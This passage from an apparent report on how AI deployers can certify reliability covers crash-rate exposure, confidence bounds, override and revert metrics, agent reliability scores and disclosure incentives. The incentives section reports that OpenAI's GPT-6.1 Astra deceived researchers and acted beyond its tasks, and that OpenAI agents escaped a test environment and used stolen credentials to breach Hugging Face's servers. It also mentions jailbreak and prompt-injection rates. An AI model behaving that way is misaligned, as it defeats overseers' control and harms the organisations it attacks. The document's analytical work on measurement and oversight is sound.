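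Insurers have a standard compromise, which is to take a weighted average of a city's own rate and the overall rate. The weight on the city's own rate is

Z = w/(w + K)

where w is the city's exposure and K is the random variation within cities divided by the real variation between them. Phoenix, with the most miles, gets a weight of 0.46 and an estimate of 4.37. Austin, with the fewest, gets 0.12 and an estimate of 6.12. A hospital or clinic with a short record could borrow from others in the same way.

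The contrast between Phoenix and Austin is probably exaggerated. Jang had no mileage by city for those months, so he divided the total according to each city's share of all Waymo's miles up to December 2025, which gave Austin 7.3 million miles for the eleven months. But the figures he cites imply that Austin had reached about 10.8 million miles by the end of 2025, and Waymo reports 21.1 million by June 2026. Austin's cars therefore drove more than 10 million miles in half a year and almost certainly more than 7.3 million in those eleven months, so the city's true crash rate was almost certainly lower than Jang's estimate. For crashes with injuries, Austin has the lowest rate of Waymo's five cities, according to Waymo's own figures. Errors in counting exposure can make one deployer look much worse than another when it isn't.

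### How many miles show that a car is safe

The best-known calculation of how much exposure is needed to support a claim about rare harm comes from automated driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its baseline. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, a figure that is another application of the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

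Real fleets will have fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to show an improvement on human drivers:

n = λ₁ × ((z₁ + z₂)/(λ₀ − λ₁))²

Here λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the cars' rate. The constants are z₁ = 1.645, for 95% confidence, and z₂ = 0.842, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If the cars are 20% safer, showing it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so showing a 20% improvement in the injury rate would take only 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone.

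Engineers of other critical software face the same limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Robotaxi fleets have grown far beyond a hundred cars since 2016, and Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

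Waymo has driven enough miles to support comparisons for more common harms. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where average human drivers in the same places would have had about 58. For crashes with any injury, the figures are about 183 and 1,024, a reduction of 82%. These comparisons needed far fewer miles than the 11 billion in the RAND calculation because serious injuries are more common than deaths and the improvement is much larger than 20%.

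The evidence built up gradually. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. Their *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles, enough to divide the crashes into eleven types. For some types, the evidence is still inconclusive. Waymo reports nine head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, against 13 expected from human drivers, but the difference is not statistically significant.

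Waymo's comparison also corrects for undetected crashes, but in the human data. US regulators estimate that drivers never report 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas federal rules require Waymo to report its own. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the cars would still have an advantage. Its exact size depends on the adjustment, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities.

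Waymo is both developer and deployer, and it publishes this analysis itself, but it also publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Insurance claims, a separate record, support the same conclusion. Jang cites a study that found two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, 92% fewer than for human drivers. The main limits of Waymo's comparison are that it covers only surface streets and that it includes all human drivers, even drunk ones, which makes the benchmark easier to beat than one based on sober, attentive drivers.

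### When an update should reset the count

The 271.3 million miles also combine many software releases. Waymo says that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and that it assesses each new release separately before use. The total is good evidence that Waymo's way of developing cars has worked, but weaker evidence about its latest release. Jang treats each release as an abrupt change in the risk.

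Pan and colleagues recommend treating every update as a repair and comparing failure rates before and after it. On that view, the clinic should restart its count whenever a change could affect the failure in question, such as a new model, prompt, drug database or group of patients. A new screen layout might change how many errors the staff notice without changing the agent's error rate, in which case the clinic should keep n and estimate d again.

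The attestation can specify such changes in advance. Similarly, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case justify how long it remains valid and explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

The cautious policy is to reset the count after every substantial change, because an update that fixes one fault can introduce another. A deployer also can't assume that a more capable model is more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

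But with a full reset, if the developer updates the model every 600 renewals, the clinic can never claim better than 2.5% on its own, however many years it runs the agent without a recorded failure. A reset also gives deployers a reason to put off repairs, since a clinic that leaves a known fault in place keeps its long record.

Statisticians have worked out ways to use part of an old system's record as evidence about its replacement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, point out that engineers have long used the failure history of old mechanical systems to assess new ones, and extend the idea to software. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, examine related arguments, such as the claim that a system is "proven in use". Both papers use Bayesian methods, which start from an assessor's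 beliefs about the failure rate and update them with the record. The usual objection to these methods is that an optimistic assessor will get an optimistic answer. The conservative version addresses this by considering every set of starting beliefs that fits what the assessor can justify and reporting the least favourable result. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, apply this approach to the probability that software will run without failure in the future.

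A simplified calculation for the clinic leaves out the grouping of patients and keeps the detection rate at one in five. If the clinic were certain that the new model fails no more often than the old one, all 3,000 renewals would count and the bound would stay at 0.5%. If it is only 97.5% sure, it can take a 97.5% bound from the record, which is 3.7/(nd), or about 0.6%. The two 2.5% chances of error add up to at most 5%, so the clinic can have at least 95% confidence in this bound, which is far better than the 2.5% bound after a full reset. But if the clinic is only 90% sure that the new model is no worse, this argument cannot give it more than 90% confidence, no matter how long the old record is.

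The old model's record therefore supports the new model only as far as there is evidence that the update did no harm. The clinic could get some of that evidence by running the new model on its 2,400 older renewals. If the two models agree on all but 30, a pharmacist can review those 30 and see which model was right. Where the models agree, the new one repeats the old one's unnoticed errors as well as its correct decisions. A replay also works less well for systems whose actions change what happens next. If a new release of driving software brakes earlier than the old one did, a recording of the original drive doesn't show how the driver behind would have reacted.

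## Which metrics a deployer can credibly certify

The clinic's calculations took for granted that everyone agreed on what a failed renewal was and that the clinic had counted every renewal. Many figures that a deployer might publish don't meet those conditions. A deployer can credibly certify a metric if it passes five tests:

1. The deployer defined the failure, or other event being counted, before it saw the results.
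2. The event shows up in the deployer's records.
3. The deployer knows the exposure, meaning the number of uses, hours or cases in which the event could have happened.
4. An outsider with access to the records could recompute the figure.
5. Staff cannot easily improve the figure without improving the system.

Pan and colleagues note that organisations rarely record exposure (how much a system is used) for AI systems, so counts of failures can't be turned into rates. They suggest measuring it in miles, hours of work or tool calls (an agent's uses of other software), depending on the system. Where only descriptions of incidents exist, they use them to study causes rather than calculate a rate.

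### Nine common metrics

Suppose a furniture retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers' messages, arrange returns and pay refunds of up to $200 without approval. The table applies the five tests to nine metrics the retailer might want to certify. "With work" means the metric passes only if the retailer does something extra, such as grading a sample of conversations.

| Metric | Defined in advance | In the records | Exposure known | Recomputable | Hard to game |
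|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | With work |
| Task completion | With work | With work | Yes | Yes | With work |
| Escalation to a human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human override | Yes | Yes | With work | Yes | No |
| Later reversal of work | Yes | With work | Yes | Yes | With work |
| Accuracy against ground truth | With work | With work | Yes | Yes | With work |
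| Errors by group | With work | With work | With work | Yes | With work |
| Actions outside permission | Yes | With work | Yes | Yes | With work |
| Incidents by severity | With work | With work | With work | With work | No |

Uptime, the share of time for which the service responds, is the metric a deployer can certify most credibly. Over a 90-day quarter, 99.9% uptime allows about two hours and ten minutes of outage, and an outsider can check the figure without the retailer's help by sending the agent a message every minute. The retailer could still inflate the figure by leaving out planned maintenance, unless the definition rules that out. Uptime also doesn't measure whether responses are correct, so an agent that gives every customer the wrong refund can still have perfect uptime.

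Task completion looks more informative, but someone has to decide when a task is complete. If the retailer counts every conversation in which the customer stopped writing, it includes customers who gave up and customers who left satisfied with a wrong answer. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case in which an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. This method could have counted that conversation as a success. The retailer can measure completion better by taking the outcome from a system that the agent doesn't control. For example, it could count a refund as complete only when the payment system shows that the right amount reached the right customer.

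The escalation rate, the share of conversations that the agent passes to an employee, is easy to count and manipulate. The retailer can halve it by hiding the button for requesting a person. It is also unclear whether a lower rate is better, because a fall could mean that the agent has learned to solve more problems or that it has stopped recognising the ones it can't solve. The retailer can certify the rate as a fact about workload, but it should also report the agent's accuracy in the conversations it kept.

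Actions outside permission are a better candidate because the retailer can check all of them instead of a sample. The payment system lists every refund, so the retailer can count the unapproved ones above $200. This works only for actions that some system other than the agent records. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's authority as if it were an untrusted service account, with separate software enforcing limits that the agent cannot waive. If the payment system refuses every unapproved refund above $200, the count will be zero however the agent behaves, and the retailer would learn more by counting refused attempts.

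Incident counts are the least certifiable of the nine metrics. The retailer hears about many incidents only through complaints, and a manager can improve the figures by reclassifying a serious incident as a moderate one. Reclassifying is harder when "serious" is defined by facts an outsider can check, such as whether the incident cost a customer more than $500 or exposed personal data.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

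Suppose supervisors at the retailer review the agent's refund decisions and overturn 1% of them. The agent may be wrong 1% of the time, with supervisors catching every error, or 10% of the time, with supervisors catching one error in ten. In the second case, 9% of decisions are wrong and go uncorrected.

In general, the override rate is

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × u

where e is the share of decisions that are wrong, c is the share of wrong decisions that supervisors overturn, and u is the share of correct decisions that they overturn by mistake. The retailer observes only the left-hand side. A high rate is ambiguous too, since supervisors who distrust the agent may overturn many correct decisions. The denominator should be the decisions that supervisors reviewed, since including the rest would make the rate look lower.

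Software companies' tools record each code review, which provides some evidence of how attentive reviewers are. A programmer typically submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, approve or reject before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

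The volume of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have come from people who read every line and found nothing wrong, but they look the same in the records as approvals from people who read nothing.

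The problem is more likely that reviewers had too much to read than that they were especially careless with AI-written work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments after the goal was set.

The evidence from open-source software, where anyone can inspect the reviews, is similar but less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026)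 found that most pull requests written by a person using AI received no explicit review before contributors closed them. Checking code is different from checking refunds, so these percentages don't apply directly to the retailer.

The retailer's override rate is informative only if the retailer also measures what share of errors its supervisors catch. It could plant known errors, as the clinic could with its prescriptions. If supervisors overturn 2% of real decisions and catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the agent's error rate is probably around 5%. This estimate assumes that supervisors rarely overturn correct decisions and that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Alternatively, a second employee could decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's answer, to avoid being influenced by it.

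### Reverted code and Goodhart's law

A deployer can also measure how much of an AI system's work people later undo. Programmers call this a revert, and the software that stores the code records each one. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while output per developer doubled.

This metric does well on the five tests. A revert is a clearly defined event, it appears in the records, and the company knows how many pull requests it merged. The company supplied the data, but outsiders did the analysis without its involvement, and none of its employees is an author. It is harder for anyone else to recompute the result, because He and colleagues published their statistical code but cannot share the data.

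The share compares reverts with all the pull requests of the same period, rather than tracking what happened to each change. By the study's estimate, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while pull requests rose to 1.8 times theirs. Rapid growth can also hide failures that take time to appear. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in January and reverts 20 of them in June, when it merges 2,000. Those reverts equal 1% of June's pull requests, although 2% of January's changes were bad. A deployer can avoid this by following each month's changes for a fixed period long enough for such failures to appear, such as six months, and certifying the share that were reverted.

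Staff can repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. He and colleagues therefore checked whether code authors were more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. They found no significant difference, though they could not see whether a fix touched the same files. They warn that both measures miss incidents, unnoticed defects and code that is becoming harder to maintain. They conclude only that the company's quality did not suddenly drop, and a company in its position couldn't credibly certify more.

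The same study illustrates the risk described by Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Merged pull requests were the target, and the easiest way to increase the count is to split one piece of work into several. The developers don't appear to have done this, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than the total. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

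But the count of merged pull requests also didn't show that human review had become less thorough. A deployer's staff may therefore improve a certified figure honestly while something that nobody certifies gets worse. One defence is to certify pairs of metrics that are hard to improve together by cheating. The retailer could pair refund speed with the share of refunds it later had to correct, so that rushing would improve one figure and worsen the other. It could also keep some checks unannounced so that staff can't target them.

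### A robot with a 96% success rate

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a robot-control model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. The company also reported that a humanoid robot succeeded 96% of the time in a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines. The robot picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers at plants in Hungary and Germany, according to *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026).

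The figure comes from Google DeepMind (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026), so it is a developer's claim about work at a deployer's site. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

Nobody can calculate how precise the 96% is without the number of attempts. The 95% confidence interval would be about 80% to 99% if the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, about 90% to 98% if it succeeded in 96 of 100, and about 95% to 97% if it succeeded in 960 of 1,000.

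The definition of an attempt also matters. If an attempt means placing one bracket, and a container needs ten, a robot with a 96% success rate would fill only about two thirds of the containers without a mistake (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), assuming mistakes are independent. If an attempt means filling a whole container, the robot would fill 96% of them correctly.

Mercedes-Benz, as the deployer, could turn this into a certifiable figure by defining a correctly filled container, counting every container the robot handled, and recording each missing or wrong bracket that workers found further down the line. It would also have to report how often an employee stepped in to help, because a success rate that includes those attempts measures the robot and the employee together.

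### Agent reliability metrics

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones, or whether its failures matter. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose twelve metrics for AI agents, grouped under four headings.

| Heading | What the metrics compare | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, actions, order of actions and costs across runs of the same task | Several runs of each task |
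| Robustness | Accuracy under faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy | Deliberate disturbances and an undisturbed baseline |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual results | A confidence score and a graded outcome for each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules and how serious the violations are | A list of rules and someone to judge violations |

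An agent gets the maximum robustness score of 1 if a disturbance doesn't lower its accuracy. An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% when its tools sometimes fail has a fault robustness of 0.75.

Predictability has two parts. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. But if it reports 80% for every task, its confidence is no help in finding the failures, so Rabanser and colleagues also measure discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. A combined score covers both:

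predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the agent's confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time scores 0.84. An agent that reported 100% confidence for each success and 0% for each failure would score 1.

The safety score is

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

with severities of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in four tasks out of 100 scores 0.99. So does an agent that commits a high-severity violation in one task out of 100, although the retailer would much rather employ the first. Rabanser and colleagues also worry about averages hiding rare, severe harm. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the mean of the other three, and treat any decline in safety as a separate matter. For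 the same reason, the retailer should certify the number of violations at each level of severity instead of the combined score.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from two sets, and each model attempted every task five times. One set had 165 tasks that required agents to browse the web and work with files. The other simulated an airline's customer service. It originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the answer key, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

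The small overall gain in reliability came mainly from the airline tasks, where scores rose moderately over 24 months of model releases. In the other tasks they hardly rose at all. The results differed between the headings:

- Consistency was low for all the models, which often failed on repeat runs of tasks that they had solved before. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
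- Most models coped well with faulty tools and changed data formats. Many did worse when the instructions used different words for the same request.
- Newer models were better calibrated, but their ability to tell their successes from their failures improved only in the airline tasks.
- The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was getting money wrong, for example by refunding an incorrect amount.

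The last finding bears directly on the retailer's agent, but it comes from only 26 tasks, and a language model judged the violations. Rabanser and colleagues also tested only one way of connecting models to their tools for each set of tasks, so the retailer's agent could behave differently even if it used one of the same models.

Seven of the twelve metrics, all those for consistency and robustness, need controlled tests. In ordinary use, each customer asks for a refund once, and the retailer can't pay that refund five times to see whether the agent does the same thing each time. Customers phrase similar requests differently, but their orders and problems also differ, so the retailer can't tell whether the wording caused a failure. The payment system may break down occasionally, but probably on the busiest days, when other things go wrong too, so the retailer can't isolate the effect of the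 outage.

The retailer could obtain these seven metrics by running the agent on a copy of its systems with invented customers. That would be worthwhile, but a certificate should describe it as a test and keep it separate from the operating record. The other five metrics can come from real conversations. The retailer would have to ask the agent for its confidence in every conversation, because Rabanser and colleagues obtained their confidence scores by asking each agent to rate itself after finishing a task.

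### A sample certificate

The most useful figure for most readers is how often the agent is wrong, but the retailer's records don't contain it. Someone has to compare the agent's answers with the correct ones, which is impractical for all 40,000 conversations in a quarter. The retailer can instead grade a random sample of 400, which takes about 33 hours at five minutes each.

Suppose the graders find 12 wrong answers, or 3%. The true share among all 40,000 could be higher or lower because of the luck of the draw. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

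(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.03, n = 400 and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, or about 700 to 2,100 wrong conversations in the quarter. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.3% to 4.7%, but it is unreliable when errors are rare.

The width of the interval depends almost entirely on how many conversations the retailer grades. If the retailer had handled four million conversations instead of 40,000, a sample of 400 would have been nearly as informative. To halve the width, the retailer would have to grade about 1,600 conversations.

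The result would support a certificate like this:

> From 1 July to 30 September 2026, version 4.2 of our customer service agent handled 40,000 written conversations, in English and Spanish, with customers in the United States. No employee checked its messages before customers saw them. We selected 400 of these conversations at random from the log and excluded none from the log or the sample. Two employees who do not work on the agent graded each one separately, and a third settled disagreements. They used a definition of a wrong answer that we adopted on 15 June 2026 and attach here. They found wrong answers in 12 conversations. We estimate that the agent gave a wrong answer in 3% of the 40,000 conversations (95% confidence interval: 1.7% to 5.2%). The interval does not allow for grading mistakes, and the estimate does not apply to other versions, uses or periods. We will keep the log, the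 sample and the grades for three years so that an auditor can repeat the calculation.

The sentence about employees checking messages affects how a reader should judge the 3%. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a person who approves an agent's work before it takes effect acts as a safeguard, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

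The retailer shouldn't shorten the certificate to "our agent is 97% accurate", which leaves out the interval and the conditions. It could promise a business partner that the error rate was below 5% if the two had agreed on that limit beforehand, because the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 4.8%. It couldn't promise a rate below 4%, even though the rate in the sample was only 3%.

The sample has to be random, because staff who choose the conversations could lower the error rate by picking ones without errors. The retailer could fix the list of all 40,000 conversations and then let an outsider supply the random numbers that select the 400. Replacing conversations that are hard to grade would also bias the result. If the graders could not decide on 20 of the 400, the retailer should report those 20 separately, since the error rate would be 8% if all of them were wrong.

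Grading mistakes can matter as much as sampling error. If graders catch only 80% of wrong answers and never mark a correct one as wrong, a measured error rate of 3% implies a true rate of 3.75%. If they also mark 1% of correct answers as wrong, the same measured rate implies a true rate of about 2.5%. Grading with a language model instead of employees would save time, but the retailer should choose a different model from the agent's, because agents built on the same model tended to fail together in experiments that Pan and colleagues cite.

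A sample large enough to estimate the overall error rate may be too small to estimate the rate for particular groups of customers. If 40 of the 400 conversations were in Spanish and one of those was wrong, the error rate for Spanish would be 2.5%, with an interval from under 1% to about 13%. The retailer could not tell whether Spanish speakers got better or much worse service than everyone else. To certify an error rate for them with the same precision, it would have to grade about 400 Spanish conversations.

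The retailer can see which language a customer writes in, but it probably doesn't know which customers are old or disabled, so it can't calculate error rates for those groups without collecting more personal data. Comparisons between groups, including the ratios that some rules on hiring tools require, are less certain than the individual rates because each rate is an estimate.

### What no deployer can certify from its own use

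The retailer can't certify that a rare catastrophic failure will never happen. A failure that occurs on average once in a million conversations has a 96% chance of not appearing in a record of 40,000, and even a much longer record without failures would only put an upper limit on the rate. The retailer can instead certify that it found no such failure, provided it also states how it searched.

The retailer also can't certify that the model's aims are good. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user never intended. The retailer's records show what the agent did in conversations about sofas. An agent with bad aims might behave just like one with good aims in those conversations, because helping customers doesn't conflict with its aims or because it has no opportunity to do anything else. The retailer can make a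 claim about the agent's conduct by certifying that it recorded no actions outside the agent's permissions.

Deployers also cannot credibly certify resistance to new attacks, but for a different reason. An error rate from ordinary use reflects customers who mostly want their problem solved, whereas an attacker searches for one message that works and can then send it thousands of times. Tests with known attacks help, but their results apply only to those attacks. When Google DeepMind announced its robot model, it reported that another model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. The company also released a set of hundreds of such prompts for testing robots. 凤凰网科技 treats the 99.5% as a score on that set, but EconoTimes notes that the company did not say it was. A retailer that tested its agent should name the attacks it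 tried and the date of the tests, since attackers may have found new ones by the time anyone reads the certificate.

Finally, the retailer can't certify that the agent will work elsewhere. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the robot model that reached 96% with metal brackets did less well in Google DeepMind's own tests. It closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. A bank considering the retailer's agent can use the certificate to decide whether a trial is worthwhile, but it would have to grade a sample of its own conversations to learn its own error rate.

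## Why developers and deployers report truthfully or stay silent

The retailer could compile its certificate honestly and then not publish it. Nobody requires it to disclose an error rate of 3%, and it would have good reasons to withhold a rate of 8%. To judge an attestation, or the lack of one, readers need to know what the company stood to gain or lose by publishing.

### The developer's incentives

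A developer sells its product, so it gains from good news about the product and loses from bad news, at least in the short run. In 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) adds that the companies held a lot of non-public information about their systems' limits and risks, with only weak duties to share some of it with governments and no duty to share it with civil society. The signatories were a small, self-selected group, but they had seen the incentives from inside the companies.

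Concern for reputation and fear of liability give developers reasons to report truthfully. If hospitals that buy from a developer every year catch it exaggerating, it loses more than one sale, because they will also doubt its later claims. A developer may also have to pay for faults that it knew about and hid. The records vendors Greenway and eClinicalWorks settled allegations of this kind. Warning customers in writing gives a developer some protection against such a claim, but it also proves that the developer knew about the fault. These pressures are weak if anyone is unlikely to discover the fault.

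Developers sometimes publish unflattering figures. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) charts developers' reported results for prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards. Attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. But the rate had been falling, so publishing the figures also let developers show progress.

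A developer can also give up sales because of its own test results. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It expected the model to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

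OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, so its decision to shelve it is evidence that other motives can outweigh commercial ones. One may have been fear of another scandal, since OpenAI had revealed in July that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Shelving the new model also cost OpenAI less than it might have, because the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and still had a recent model to sell.

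A single case can't show how often safety concerns stop a release, because outsiders learn about a shelved model only if someone tells them. They also can't count the models that did badly in internal tests and went on sale anyway.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company's candour also depends on whether its employees feel able to pass on bad news. In early October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

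OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

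According to later reports, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, 2026). The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

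The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak says the company told him orally, not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says she heard that she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. The three wrote in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

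The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI has not disclosed its specific findings, and the researchers can't easily prove what they didn't send, especially in chats that delete automatically. A company has to stop its staff from leaking designs, and if it can't, it may let in fewer outside evaluators.

But the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking, whichever account is true. An employee who saw a security guard escort METR's main contact out of the building, and doesn't know exactly which rule he broke, may tell METR less. The researchers wrote that colleagues were already afraid to speak up, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access. Transluce announced its six-week review inside OpenAI the following month, so the company has not shut out all outsiders.

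On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin reports that their letter cites a New York Times story about two employees who, months before the Hugging Face break-in, warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August.

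### The deployer's incentives

A deployer has to deal with many of the consequences of failures, so it has a reason to want the truth, at least in private. If the triage tool sends a woman with a heart attack to the waiting room, the hospital has to treat her, face her family and perhaps defend a lawsuit. It therefore gains from counting such cases and telling the developer, who may be able to fix the fault.

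Publishing the count is less attractive. A lawyer for any of the 60 patients the tool missed could quote it in court. A rival hospital could learn for free which tool to avoid, or use the figure in its advertising. The chief medical officer who signs the statement may also have chosen the tool.

Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe mentioned a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and said that much of the relevant information is proprietary. One asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures. Others pointed out that monitoring is expensive and that customers have to want it before a supplier will build it. Even a company willing to report may have promised its business customers not to share their data.

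Some software licences bar customers from publishing test results without the supplier's consent. In 2020 a US federal rule prohibited developers of certified health-record software from restricting most of what customers say about its usability, its security and their experience with it. A bank or retailer that buys an AI agent would have to negotiate the right to speak this openly itself.

The other obstacle is that shared evidence is a public good. One hospital's use of a published report doesn't leave less for the others, and the hospital that wrote it can't easily charge them. Suppose a hospital discovers that the triage tool gives wrong ratings to patients on a common heart drug. A public report would save each of 1,000 hospitals $5,000 but cost its author $220,000 in legal advice, staff time and lost business (these figures are invented). The hospitals would gain about $5 million in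 total. The author would gain at most $5,000, and probably less because it already knows about the fault. Each hospital would therefore prefer that another one write the report.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economic theory gives a reason to expect disclosure anyway. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, argue that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who says nothing. Sellers who know this will disclose everything, except perhaps those with the worst product, who gain nothing by disclosing.

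Suppose hospitals miss 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5% of urgent cases, and each rate is equally common. If no hospital publishes, readers assume that each has the average rate of 3%. Hospitals with rates of 1% and 2% look worse than they are, so they publish. Readers then know that the silent hospitals have rates of 3% to 5%, and the process repeats:

| Rates of the hospitals still silent | Rate that readers assume | Who gains by publishing |
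|---|---|---|
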